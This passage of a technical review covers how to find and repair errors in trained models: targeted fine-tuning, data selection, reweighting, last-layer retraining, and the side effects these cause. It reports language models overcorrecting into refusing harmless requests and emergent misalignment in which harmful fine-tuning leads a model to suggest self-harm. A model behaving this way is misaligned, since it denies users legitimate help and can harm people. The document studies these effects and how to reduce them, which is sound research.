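The 19 control groups are a better check. They contain inputs that resemble a repaired group but need a different answer. The original model often mistook lemons next to tea for consommé, so one control group consisted of actual consommé. Others showed microwaves in kitchens and witches with cauldrons. Average accuracy on the control groups went from 91.3% to 91.9% in the main results, or to 91.2% in the appendix. Either change is less than a point, so the model hadn't started to answer "lemon" and "banana" everywhere.

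One reason may be that the training was very light. Gao and colleagues report five steps with 16 images at a time and a small learning rate, settings they chose because these reduced accuracy on ImageNet only slightly in early trials. If a step means one batch, as it normally does, the training used only 80 of the 600 photographs, fewer than three per group. If it means a full pass through the data, the model was trained on every photograph five times. The paper doesn't specify which, and anyone who wants to copy the method would need to know.

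Chen and colleagues had a more mixed result when they used fine-tuning to fix a single bug. Their small classifier for five kinds of bear recognised only 50% of white, sitting teddy bears. After they fine-tuned it on 20 new pictures of such teddy bears, going through them 20 times, it recognised 87.5% of them. Accuracy also rose from 84.0% to 86.2% on groups that shared one of the two tags, "white" or "sitting". On groups that shared neither, it fell from 82.9% to 79.1%, which they attribute to overfitting.

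The rise in accuracy from 50% to 87.5% is weak evidence that fine-tuning fixed the bug itself. Every training picture showed a teddy bear, so the model may just have become more likely to give that answer. The researchers did not test this by fine-tuning on 20 ordinary teddy bear pictures for comparison. They also tested the model on the same validation images in which they had found the bug. The model may have gotten some of those wrong by chance, and almost any further training could have corrected those errors. The group may also have been tiny. For example, 8 and then 14 correct answers out of 16 would give the same percentages.

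The AdaVision experiment is much stronger, but it covers only one large model, six classes and one round of repair. Gao and colleagues suggest that several rounds of testing and fine-tuning might do more. They also warn that smaller models may be more prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training.

### Choosing pictures from a larger pool

Developers can take the pictures that best match the model's failures from a labelled pool and add them to the training data, instead of searching the web for one group at a time. HiBug2 tags the whole pool and first takes the pictures that fit the worst groups. Jain and colleagues find a direction from easy to hard examples in CLIP's embedding space, and add the pictures that lie furthest towards the hard end.

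Both papers compare this with adding the same number of random pictures from the same pool. Jain and colleagues tested it in 2022 on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 20 broad categories, and Chen and colleagues ran their three tests in 2025.

| Task | Pictures added | Before | Random pictures | Chosen pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 broad categories (Jain and colleagues) | 2,000 | 69.6 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
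| Five kinds of bear (Chen and colleagues) | 500 | 78.0 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| Locating people's joints (Chen and colleagues) | 1,240 | 82.2 | 82.9 | 83.9 |
| Detecting objects in street scenes (Chen and colleagues) | 500 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 68.3 |

The first two rows show accuracy in per cent. The other two show average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a model finds more of what it should and raises fewer false alarms.

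Chosen pictures worked better than random ones every time, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. Random pictures produced about two thirds of the gain from chosen ones on the 20 categories and on bears, but only an eighth of it on street scenes. The bear classifier had learned from just 500 pictures per class, so almost any extra pictures would probably have helped. The street-scene detector had already been trained on a large general collection and then on 1,000 street scenes, so another 500 random ones added very little. Targeting may therefore matter most when a model has already seen plenty of ordinary examples.

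The bear result is also less certain than it looks, because the test set had only 250 pictures. The lead of 2.2 points over random selection, averaged over five runs, is five or six pictures. Accuracy rose by 5.9 points in total with the chosen pictures. Chen and colleagues report this as 7.6% because they measure the gain relative to the starting accuracy.

All the scores in the table are for whole test sets, so they don't show whether any particular bug got smaller. Jain and colleagues checked this for bugs they had planted by removing many of the training pictures of one kind in each broad category, such as beavers among the aquatic mammals. The chosen pictures raised accuracy on these rare kinds more than random pictures or pictures on which the model had low confidence. This is an easy case, though, because a shortage of certain pictures had caused the failures and the pool contained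 more of them. More pictures of the same kind may help less with a bug that has another cause.

### Generating the missing pictures

When there is no pool to choose from, an image generator can produce pictures that match the description of the bug. Jain and colleagues tried this with a fairly weak classifier trained on a fifth of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. For each class, they took the caption their method had matched to the hardest examples, such as "a photo of a white cat on the grass", and used Stable Diffusion to make 100 pictures from it. They then retrained the classifier's last layer on the original training data and the generated pictures.

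The classifier was fine-tuned on generated pictures and tested on real photographs. Pictures generated from the hard captions improved accuracy on the photographs closest to those captions more than 100 generic generated pictures per class did. Pictures generated from captions for easy groups, such as cats indoors, improved accuracy on those groups no more than generic ones did. Targeting therefore seems to have helped only where the classifier had trouble.

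Fine-tuning on the generated pictures also reduced overall accuracy, from 79.1% to 78.4% with generic pictures and to 77.8% with hard ones. In the earlier experiment, adding real pictures from a pool raised overall accuracy. The two experiments used different data and retrained different parts of the network, so they don't prove that real pictures are better. But a developer who uses generated pictures to fix errors on white cats should expect to lose some accuracy elsewhere.

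### Giving the group more weight

If the training data already contain examples of the group, developers can make those examples count for more without collecting anything. Training normally minimises the sum of the losses on all examples. Reweighting multiplies the loss on the group's examples by a factor $h$:

$$\sum_{i \notin \text{group}} \ell_i \; + \; h \sum_{i \in \text{group}} \ell_i$$

Jain and colleagues retrained the classifier that told old faces from young ones. Its training data had four times as many old men as old women, and four times as many young women as young men. Before retraining, they doubled the weight ($h = 2$) of every training picture that their method predicted the classifier would get wrong.

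Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.8% on old women and from 56.8% to 59.0% on young men. It fell by about a point on young women and hardly changed on old men. Doubling the weight of *all* the old women and young men, using the true annotations, worked only slightly better (56.9% and 60.0%) and lowered accuracy on old men by 3.2 points. The method for finding the examples was therefore nearly as good as using the true annotations, but the repair was weak, leaving accuracy on the two failing groups more than 30 points below accuracy on the other two.

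There are two likely reasons. Doubling the weight only halves the imbalance, from 4:1 to 2:1. The network also makes almost no errors on its training data, so by the end of training the loss on these examples is close to zero, and doubling it changes very little.

Stronger versions of fine-tuning on the errors can help much more. Ghosh and colleagues tested Just Train Twice, a method that trains a model once, gives extra weight to the examples it got wrong, and trains again. On blond-hair classification, the method raised accuracy on the worst group from 62.2% to 87.2%, though results varied widely between runs. But on one set of mammograms, it slightly lowered accuracy on the worst group, from 69.8% to 68.5%.

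### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier combines the features that the earlier layers compute into a score for each class. A bug may arise because this layer gives a shortcut too much weight, even though the earlier layers represent the right property well. In that case, retraining only the last layer may remove the bug.

As a simple example, suppose a classifier has one feature for the shape of a bird (+1 for a water bird and −1 for a land bird) and one for the background (+1 for water and −1 for land). It answers "water bird" if the score is positive:

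$$\text{score} = 1 \times \text{shape} + 1.5 \times \text{background}$$

A water bird on land scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the classifier gets it wrong. If developers retrain the two weights on data in which each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, the background no longer helps predict the answer, so its weight falls towards zero and the same bird scores about 1. This works only because the network already had a feature for shape. New weights in the last layer won't help if the earlier layers can't distinguish a snowy stop sign from a white billboard.

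LADDER repairs a classifier by retraining a separate copy of its last layer for each suspected shortcut. It uses the classifier's own representation to predict which held-out images contain the shortcut, then builds a balanced set from those images to retrain the copy. For each new image, LADDER uses the layer whose shortcut best matches the image.

Ghosh and colleagues compared this with ordinary training and several other methods, including deep feature reweighting (DFR), which also retrains the last layer on balanced data but needs people to annotate the groups. The table shows accuracy on the worst group. For the medical images, that group is patients who have the condition but not the feature the classifier relies on (a chest drain in the X-rays, calcium deposits in the mammograms).

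| Images | Ordinary training | DFR | LADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 88.2% | 91.4% |
| Blond hair (CelebA) | 62.2% | 87.1% | 88.9% |
| Collapsed lungs (NIH) | 60.3% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
| Breast cancer (RSNA) | 69.8% | 71.2% | 76.4% |
| Breast abnormalities (VinDr) | 45.6% | 68.1% | 82.5% |

These gains are much larger than those Jain and colleagues got by doubling the weights. On the first two datasets, DFR already achieved most of the improvement, so the main benefit there comes from retraining the last layer on balanced data. LADDER's main advantage is that nobody has to annotate groups, and the language model that suggests the shortcuts cost only about $28 in total. LADDER's lead over DFR is larger on mammograms. Ghosh and colleagues report it as 7.3% and 21.1%, but those figures are relative, and the absolute differences are 5.2 and 14.4 points.

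Surprisingly, guessed groups work better than annotated ones. LADDER may gain from having several last layers, since DFR has only one, but the rule for choosing between them is odd. The classifier fails on patients *without* a chest drain, and their X-rays should match the description of a chest drain poorly, so LADDER will tend to use a layer that it retrained for some other shortcut. The reported results don't explain why this works.

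Some of LADDER's gain over ordinary training could also come from training on extra data. LADDER uses held-out images that ordinary training never used, and none of the six methods in the main comparison retrains the last layer on those same images without balancing them. The extra data probably accounts for little of the 22-point improvement on Waterbirds, but it could matter more for the RSNA mammograms, where the improvement is less than 7 points.

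For collapsed lungs, the repair reduced the share of missed cases among patients without a drain from about 40% to 24%. That is a substantial improvement, but the classifier still misses too many of these cases for a doctor to rely on it.

### Errors that need a corrected answer first

Most of these repairs are for classifiers, partly because a classifier's errors are easy to turn into training data. When someone searches for photographs of lemons beside tea and marks the answer "consommé" as a failure, the right label is already known to be "lemon". Training can then minimise the usual loss, which is smallest when the model gives the right label a probability close to 1:

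$$-\log p(\text{lemon})$$

Marking a caption or a detection as wrong doesn't supply the right answer. In the AdaVision study, people flagged captions that misidentified oven mitts, but they didn't write better ones. Gao and colleagues note that somebody would have to label such failures before they could be used for ordinary fine-tuning.

For a detector, even the pictures that passed may need new boxes, because a picture passed if the detector found just one of several fire hydrants. Training on such a picture with only one box treats the other hydrants as background and teaches the detector to ignore them.

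Chen and colleagues avoided this work in their street-scene test because they took the 500 extra pictures from KITTI, a driving dataset that already has boxes. This isn't an option for photographs that come straight from the web.

Gao and colleagues mention another option, which is to train on the information that an answer is *wrong*. For a wrong answer $a$, one such loss is

$$-\log\bigl(1 - p(a)\bigr)$$

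Penalising a wrong answer lowers its probability but doesn't indicate which other answer should become more likely. With 1,000 classes, ruling out "consommé" still leaves 999. A caption has far more alternatives, many of which are also wrong. If a detector misses a stop sign completely, there may be no wrong answer to penalise, because the error is a missing box.

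## How a repair creates new errors and how to prevent it

Fine-tuning on a bug can make a model fail on inputs it used to get right. If the new errors are on inputs that resemble the repaired group but need a different answer, the repair has overcorrected. If they are on unrelated inputs, the likely cause is catastrophic forgetting. A repair can also teach the model a new shortcut when a cue happens to correlate with the right answers in the repair data, which causes errors on other inputs that contain the cue. A safeguard against one of these problems may not prevent the others.

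### Overcorrection

Ribeiro and Lundberg fine-tuned a sentiment classifier based on RoBERTa-Large, a text model from 2019, to stop it labelling neutral statements about immigration as negative. They used tests such as "I am for refugee immigration". The classifier then got the neutral statements right, but it also often answered "neutral" for strongly positive or negative statements about immigration, including the negative statement "I oppose the Muslim ban".

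A much simpler classifier with invented numbers shows why this happens. Suppose it scores the tone of a sentence as −1 if neutral and 2 if angry, adds $w$ if the sentence mentions immigration, and answers "negative" if the total is above zero. At first $w$ is 2, so a neutral sentence about immigration scores 1 and the classifier gets it wrong. If the repair data contain only sentences like this, the loss for each one is

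$$\log(1 + e^{\,w - 1})$$

The loss keeps falling as $w$ falls, so training can push $w$ below 0, the value at which mentioning immigration would make no difference. At $w = -3$, an angry sentence about immigration scores −1, and the classifier no longer labels it negative. Adding one angry sentence to the data adds a second loss, $\log(1 + e^{-(w+2)})$, which rises as $w$ falls. The total loss is smallest at $w = -0.5$, where the neutral sentence scores −1.5, the angry one scores 1.5, and the classifier labels both correctly.

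Ribeiro and Lundberg did much the same in their next round, adding negative statements such as "I am against all deportations", and the classifier then classified both kinds correctly. They also warn that a repair can be too narrow and leave the model failing on related sentences like "I have a work visa".

In language models, the best-studied overcorrection is refusing harmless requests. A model trained to refuse harmful requests starts refusing harmless ones that use similar words. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, measured this by having GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a question about how to open one legally. They used a version of Llama 3 that had been modified to refuse very little. It refused 3.6% of the harmless rewrites before training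 and all of them after training on harmful requests alone.

The usual remedy is to add harmless requests with helpful answers to the training data. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general examples with 248 examples made from the harmless rewrites.

| Harmless data in the mix | General requests refused | School maths problems refused | Harmless requests that look harmful refused | Harmful requests answered |
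|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| 22,000 general examples | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| 248 matched examples | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

The matched examples prevented far more overcorrection than the general data, with about a ninetieth as much data. But they had to match closely. When Xue and colleagues used looser rewrites, which could leave out a detail of the original request, the refusal rate on general requests rose from 21.1% to 54.6%, almost as high as with the general data.

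Even the close matches didn't solve the problem. On this model, all five of Xue and colleagues' refusal rates ended above the starting level, although they write that their method brought refusals below it. The model also answered more harmful requests than it did with the general data. They counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so the figures are approximate, but that doesn't explain such a large gap between the two mixes.

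These results strongly support using control groups and including some control examples in the training data. These control examples should differ from the repaired group mainly in whatever changes the right answer. Careful labelling alone isn't enough. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models may still refuse harmless requests after training with correct labels.

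### New shortcuts

Ribeiro and Lundberg also repaired a model that decides whether two questions are duplicates. Using one set of tests, they trained it to label "How do I become more patient" and "How do I become less irritable" as duplicates. The model then gave the same label to unrelated pairs such as "more British" and "less American". It had learned to look for "more" in one question and "less" in the other without checking whether the adjectives were opposites.

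A few hundred fine-tuning examples can teach a model an unintended shortcut. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced several such shortcuts to the training data of Tülu 3, an open language model with 940,000 published fine-tuning examples. About 250 of these correct a false assumption in a question, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane. They were meant to make the model less willing to agree with mistakes, but it learned to reject questions in this form even when the assumption was true. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

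To confirm the cause, Murray and colleagues trained new models with different numbers of these examples. Using fewer of them reduced the wrong denials, and so did adding correctly answered questions about real inventors. Balancing the data this way removed many of these errors, and every version still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

Current commercial models may well have similar problems. Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from 2025, whether 5 + 8 = 13. It responded that the equation was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Its training data aren't public, so nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the cause is the same.

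Later training doesn't always remove a shortcut. In one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, many questions used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and most answers called a Python algebra library. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it sometimes invents the library's output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary maths questions, the model called the library 50% more often and its accuracy fell. This happened even after a later stage of training had rewarded the model for correct maths answers.

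In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted misleading cues of different strengths in training data and found that models often, but not always, got worse as the cues got stronger. None of the three training methods they compared was best on every task. Checking what the repaired model does is therefore a more dependable protection than switching methods.

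### AdaTest's debugging loop

Ribeiro and Lundberg expect repairs to cause overcorrection and shortcuts, so after fine-tuning on a set of failures, a person runs AdaTest's search again on the repaired model, adds any new failures to the data and fine-tunes again. Tests used for training can no longer measure the repair, but a person can quickly find new ones with AdaTest.

They tested this loop on two versions of RoBERTa-Large, one that detected duplicate questions and one that labelled sentences as positive, neutral or negative. To look for side effects, they used existing CheckList test suites, which cover many topics. A model failed a topic if it got more than 20% of that topic's tests wrong. At the start, the question model failed 22 of 53 topics and the sentiment model failed 11 of 39.

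For each task, they chose six topics with high failure rates and repaired them in two ways. The simpler way used 50 of CheckList's template sentences per topic, and using up to 500 gave similar results. The other way started with five examples and repeated the debugging loop until new failures became hard to find. This averaged 2.8 rounds and 42 tests per topic for questions, and 3.8 rounds and 56 tests for sentiment. In both cases, half of the training mixture was original data, to prevent forgetting.

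Ribeiro and Lundberg trained each repair with three random seeds. They counted a topic as fixed or broken only if its error rate crossed 20% and the change was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the vast majority of cases, the loop fixed the topics used for training and some others without breaking any. Training on the template sentences often broke other topics.

AdaTest's repeated rounds seem to matter, because models trained only on tests from the first round also tended to break topics. The difference might also be partly because AdaTest's sentences are more varied than the templates. In another comparison, on the question task, training on about 250 AdaTest tests fixed 11 topics and broke none. Training on thousands of examples from Polyjuice, a tool that rewrites sentences to change their meaning, fixed two and broke one.

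The table shows accuracy after repairing all six topics. PAWS consists of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning, and DynaSent contains sentences chosen to be hard for sentiment models.

| Test data | Before | After template data | After AdaTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: validation set | 91.9% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| Questions: PAWS | 44.4% | 32.9% | 53.8% |
| Sentiment: validation set | 76.8% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
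| Sentiment: DynaSent | 62.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

AdaTest's repair lowered the question model's score on its validation set by 0.8 points, a small but statistically significant loss. The one-point loss on the sentiment validation set wasn't significant. But accuracy rose by 9.4 points on PAWS and 5 points on DynaSent. The PAWS result is still poor, given that random guessing would get 50%.

The count of broken topics may also miss some damage. A topic whose error rate rose from 2% to 18% wouldn't count as broken, though many users would notice the change.

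The loop also worked for a company team whose model picked out tasks in emails and meeting notes. The team had already tested the model with CheckList and added training data written by GPT-3. One member then ran the debugging loop for about three hours. An early round taught the model to label "the experiment will be run next week" as a task, but the model then began to mislabel "the event will be attended by the dean" as one too. The next round exposed and fixed this error. On two new datasets, the model's F1 score, which penalizes both missed tasks and false alarms, was about 77, compared with 66 after the team's earlier repair and 51 to 54 for the original model.

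### What an unchanged average can hide

The two repairs of the question model give almost the same results on the validation set, 91.0% and 91.1%, but one lowered accuracy on PAWS by 11.5 points and the other raised it by 9.4. The validation set presumably contains too few pairs like those in PAWS to show the difference.

An average can also stay the same because gains cancel losses. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compare answers one question at a time. They count the questions a model got right before training and wrong afterwards, and separately those it got wrong before and right afterwards. The average reveals only the difference:

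$$\text{change in accuracy} = \text{share gained} - \text{share lost}$$

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly, and a repair makes it lose 60 of those correct answers and gain 60 new ones. Its accuracy stays at 90%, but it makes new errors on 6% of the questions. The gains don't make up for the losses if some of the lost answers are facts about drug doses and the new ones are facts about football.

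Some of the lost answers may only have been lucky guesses. With $k$ options per question, and accuracies $a$ before and $a'$ after, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share lost by chance as

$$\frac{1 - a}{k - 1} \times (1 - a')$$

With four options and 90% accuracy, this is about 0.3%, or three of the 60 lost answers. The formula assumes that a model picks each option with equal probability when it has to guess. It also leaves out the randomness in how language models usually pick their words, which can make the same model give different answers on two runs. Running the original model twice would show how many answers change without any repair.

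Control groups avoid much of the problem with averages, but small ones can miss serious damage. Suppose a repair breaks six answers in a control group of 50 and corrects one, so accuracy falls by 10 percentage points. If the repair had no real effect on the group, each of the seven changes would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. Six or more would be losses about 6% of the time, so the drop wouldn't be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

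### Which safeguards work on current models

The standard way to protect against forgetting is to mix original training data into the fine-tuning set. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) points out that this is rarely possible with language models, because developers keep some or all of the pretraining data private. Developers can still use that data to repair their own models, but anyone else needs a substitute.

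General data can work as a substitute, judging by experiments on emergent misalignment, a severe kind of unintended spread. Fine-tuning a model on harmful answers in one field makes it give harmful answers in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm when asked an everyday question. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model, on 5,400 examples from one field at a time. The table shows how often the model then gave misaligned answers to general questions.

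| Training data | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Good answers | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Harmful answers | 4.0% | 25.3% | 19.8% | 26.3% |
| Harmful answers, plus 5% random general data | 0.6% | 2.3% | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| Harmful answers, plus 5% selected general data | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Harmful answers, with a penalty for drifting | 0.4% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 2.0% |

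Adding 5% of random general data prevented about 87% of the misaligned answers on average, and selected data prevented 94%. Kaczér and colleagues selected answers that were much less probable under deliberately misaligned models than under the original model. They then removed refusals, because too many of them made the model's other answers less coherent.

Most repairs use correct answers, so the second row is closer to an ordinary repair. It shows little misalignment, but the share of incoherent answers to general questions rose from 1.1% to 10.7% after training on good code and to 9.6% after training on good security advice. Each figure comes from a single run, and an automatic judge scored the answers, so small differences between rows are not reliable.

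The penalty in the last row works by adding a term to the loss:

$$\text{loss on the new data} + \lambda\, D(\text{new model}, \text{original model})$$

$D$ measures how much the two models' predicted probabilities differ on the training data, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty can also block the repair. When Kaczér and colleagues tried to teach the model arithmetic with the meanings of the symbols swapped, it reached 30% to 38% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning but at most 1% with the penalty. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew. It therefore seems riskiest when a repair has to reverse something the model has learned firmly.

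Other recent work supports preserving old behaviour during training. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) reduced harmful outputs after fine-tuning by up to 41% with only 0.05% more data. They chose safety examples for their type of response and for variety. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) studies behaviour that a model learns under one system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model). The new behaviour spread less beyond that prompt when training preserved the model's default behaviour.

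Training for only a few steps on little data protects mainly against forgetting. Harmon and colleagues found little forgetting in instruction-tuned models that developers had trained briefly on a small set of worked solutions. With larger datasets the results varied, and some models trained mainly on code forgot a lot. Part of this was a change in answer format rather than lost knowledge, since some of these models put their answers inside Python code.

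Light training does much less to prevent overcorrection and shortcuts. Tülu 3 picked up its habit of denying inventions from about 250 examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that language models start refusing harmless requests early in safety training, so stopping early may not help. According to *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, updates are most likely to damage old abilities while the loss is high, which is usually at the start. A repair's loss starts high because it trains on examples the model gets wrong. Lowering the learning rate at the beginning may therefore be safer than cutting the number of steps.

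Weight averaging tries to undo forgetting after training. It blends the parameters $\theta$ of the original and repaired models:

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{original}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{repaired}}$$

A larger $\alpha$ brings back more of the old model but also more of the bug. Harmon and colleagues tried this averaging on three language models, and it didn't reliably reduce forgetting. For two of them, mixing in even a little of the original model made performance worse. These models had been trained much more heavily than in a typical repair, so their parameters had probably moved further from their original values. Averaging might work better after a light repair, but it needs testing each time.

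Retesting is the only one of these safeguards that can catch all three kinds of damage, provided the tests cover the right inputs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, automated a loop of this kind. AI agents repeatedly proposed ways to train a small language model out of a known failure, such as flattering users or inventing facts, and a separate program tested each result on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed. It then combined the results as a geometric mean:

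$$(c_1 \times c_2 \times \cdots \times c_n)^{1/n}$$

If a repair closes 60% of the gap on three benchmarks and none of it on a fourth, the ordinary average is 45% but the geometric mean is zero. With the geometric mean, gains on some benchmarks can't make up for a complete lack of progress on another. The program also rejected methods that clearly lowered scores for general knowledge, maths or following instructions, but that check relies on averages, so it could miss the loss of a narrow ability.

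### The case against patching

In their July 2026 position paper, *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, Chang, Shen and colleagues object to repairing errors as they turn up. They argue that developers should start from a list of everything a system has to handle. When an error occurs, developers should identify the broader requirement behind it and repair the model to meet that requirement.

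Their first premise is that a patch fixes only the error that prompted it. They cite a fatal 2023 crash in which a self-driving system hit a parked fire engine, and a 2025 incident with a parked school bus. They infer that the company had patched the first problem without fixing its cause, trouble with stopped public-service vehicles. This evidence is weak because they have no direct information about a patch, and the headlines of the articles they cite name two different Tesla products. The 2025 incident also seems to have been a demonstration, since the headline is about child-sized dummies.

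The second premise is that rare errors take too long to appear. Chang and colleagues imagine $M$ scenarios that a model fails on, one of which comes up at random in each round. If a patch works with probability $p_R$ and fixes one scenario, the expected number of rounds needed to fix them all is

$$\frac{M}{p_R}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{M}\right)$$

Fixing all 1,000 scenarios takes about 8,300 rounds if patches work 90% of the time. The last ten scenarios take 39% of those rounds, because by then most rounds bring up a scenario that is already fixed.

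The third premise is that errors share causes. If the scenarios fall into $K$ equal groups, and a broader repair fixes a whole group with probability $p_P$, $K$ and $p_P$ replace $M$ and $p_R$ in the formula. With 50 groups and broader repairs that work 30% of the time, the total falls to about 750 rounds. In this example, the broader approach would take fewer rounds even if its repairs were 30 times less likely to work than patches. Chang and colleagues add that every round uses staff time and risks making the model worse.

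The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that a patch never helps with any other scenario. If each successful patch also fixed nine related scenarios, patching would take about 580 rounds, fewer than the broader approach. Real repairs do help with other scenarios to some extent. Repairing six question topics with AdaTest fixed 11 topics, and fine-tuning on AdaVision's groups also raised accuracy on failing groups that nobody had tried to fix.

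The best recent evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner. For all ten failures they studied, the top-scoring method also reduced the failure on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods they selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size. However, when the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. This supports part of Chang and colleagues' argument, since a repair aimed at one narrow set of errors may fix little else. The study also shows that developers can repair a known failure more broadly by using varied examples of it, without first listing everything the system must do.

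Such a list would be hard to make. Chang and colleagues present six open problems, including how to find all the relevant requirements and how to match an error to them. They don't test their approach on a real model. Their calculation assumes that every scenario is equally common. In practice, common errors tend to appear first, so patching can remove much of the harm early even if the rarest errors take years to appear. The calculation also assumes that repairs cause no forgetting, although a broader repair may change more of the model's behaviour.

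Chang and colleagues accept that patching may be enough when errors are few, have little in common, or are much harder to fix as a group, and that an urgent failure may need an immediate patch. They also describe AdaTest-style testing as closer to their own approach, because it covers a type of behaviour before every failure has appeared. Their argument is strongest against fine-tuning on the reported errors alone, and much weaker against describing the bug, searching for varied examples of it and retesting the model after each repair.

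## Errors and repairs in language models

Most of the repairs described so far were for models that choose from a short list of labels. When a language model writes free text, its errors are harder to count and group. A question like "What does this drug contain?" has many acceptable answers, so someone has to decide what a good answer must include before marking any answer wrong. A single answer can also contain several errors.

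Agents, language models that carry out tasks over many steps, add another difficulty because a mistake may become visible long after its cause. *OmicsBench* (2026), a bioinformatics test for agents, describes agents that tested only the candidate genes on a list they had written themselves. Any expected gene missing from the list was excluded from then on, but this became visible only in the final submission.

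### Three ways to sort the same failures

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reproduces several failed answers in full. Three of them show how much the groups depend on which feature of the errors people sort by.

The first question asks for the positive whole numbers that satisfy $a^3 + b^3 + c^3 = 2001$. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite found all three solutions, the orderings of 10, 10 and 1, but gave only one as its final answer. The second asks what Tasmar, a drug for Parkinson's disease, contains. GPT-4o named the active ingredient and described the drug's use and side effects, but left out the 13 inactive ingredients in the reference answer. The third quotes a 1931 speech by Stalin about Russia's many defeats and asks which later Soviet decision it best supports. DeepSeek-V3 chose the launch of Sputnik, but the right answer was the creation of the Warsaw Pact.

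| Failed answer | Question topic | Kind of mistake | Missing skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution out of three | Mathematics | Left something out | Checking that an answer is complete |
| No inactive ingredients | Medicine | Left something out | Working out what a question asks for |
| Sputnik | History | Misread the question | Working out what a question asks for |

These three failures are about different topics, but the first two are the same kind of mistake, and the last two involve the same missing skill. Each way of grouping them suggests different training data. Someone who sorts by topic would collect more questions about medicine, which probably wouldn't help with either of the other two failures.

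The skill column involves the most guesswork, because an answer doesn't show why the model went wrong. GPT-4o may have understood the question and assumed that a patient wouldn't want a list of fillers, in which case its answer is arguably fine. On the equation, Gemini also stopped searching soon after it found a solution, so it never showed that there were no others. Training it to report all three orderings would correct the final answer but leave that gap in the reasoning.

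### AutoDetect: searching by topic

An early system for finding such weaknesses automatically was Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDetect*, which divides the work among three language-model agents:

1. The examiner takes a description of a task, such as mathematics, and divides it into categories and narrower "knowledge points".
2. The questioner writes five questions for each knowledge point. The tested model answers them, and GPT-4 writes a reference answer and scores the model's answer out of ten. A score of three or less counts as a failure.
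3. The questioner looks at the earlier questions, ranked by score, and writes new ones that the model is likely to get wrong.
4. The assessor reads the failures and suggests knowledge points that the examiner missed.

Failures are grouped by the knowledge point each question was written for, so the groups are topics. In 2024 the search found failures in 69.0% of Llama 2 7B's answers, 36.1% of GPT-3.5's and 21.5% of Llama 3 70B's. As with any adaptive search, these rates overstate how often the models failed in use. Some of the failures were surprisingly basic for models that did well on maths benchmarks. For example, when asked for the largest angle of a triangle with sides of 7, 24 and 25, Mistral Large answered 82.82 degrees, but the correct answer is 90.

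Three annotators checked a sample of 150 questions. They found 98.0% of the questions reasonable and 87.3% of the reference answers correct, and they agreed with 88.7% of GPT-4's verdicts. GPT-4's mistakes as a judge matter most for strong models. Llama 3 70B failed only 10.2% of the instruction-following tests, about as often as GPT-4 disagreed with the annotators, so many of those failures may not be real. Because the annotators checked only individual questions, their results don't show whether a model would keep failing on new questions about the same knowledge point.

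### EvalTree: finding weak branches

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing benchmark and a record of which questions a model got right. A language model first describes the skill that each question requires, without mentioning the question's content. EvalTree embeds these descriptions and clusters them with k-means, then splits each cluster again until every question is on its own. It chooses the number of clusters at each split by how well separated they are. A language model then names each branch, from the bottom up, by summarising the skills below it.

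EvalTree uses ordinary clustering, which tended to hide bugs inside broad topics when applied to photographs. Clustering works better here because EvalTree groups questions by skill and looks for weak branches at every level of detail. Each branch also includes the questions that the model got right, so its actual failure rate can be calculated. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

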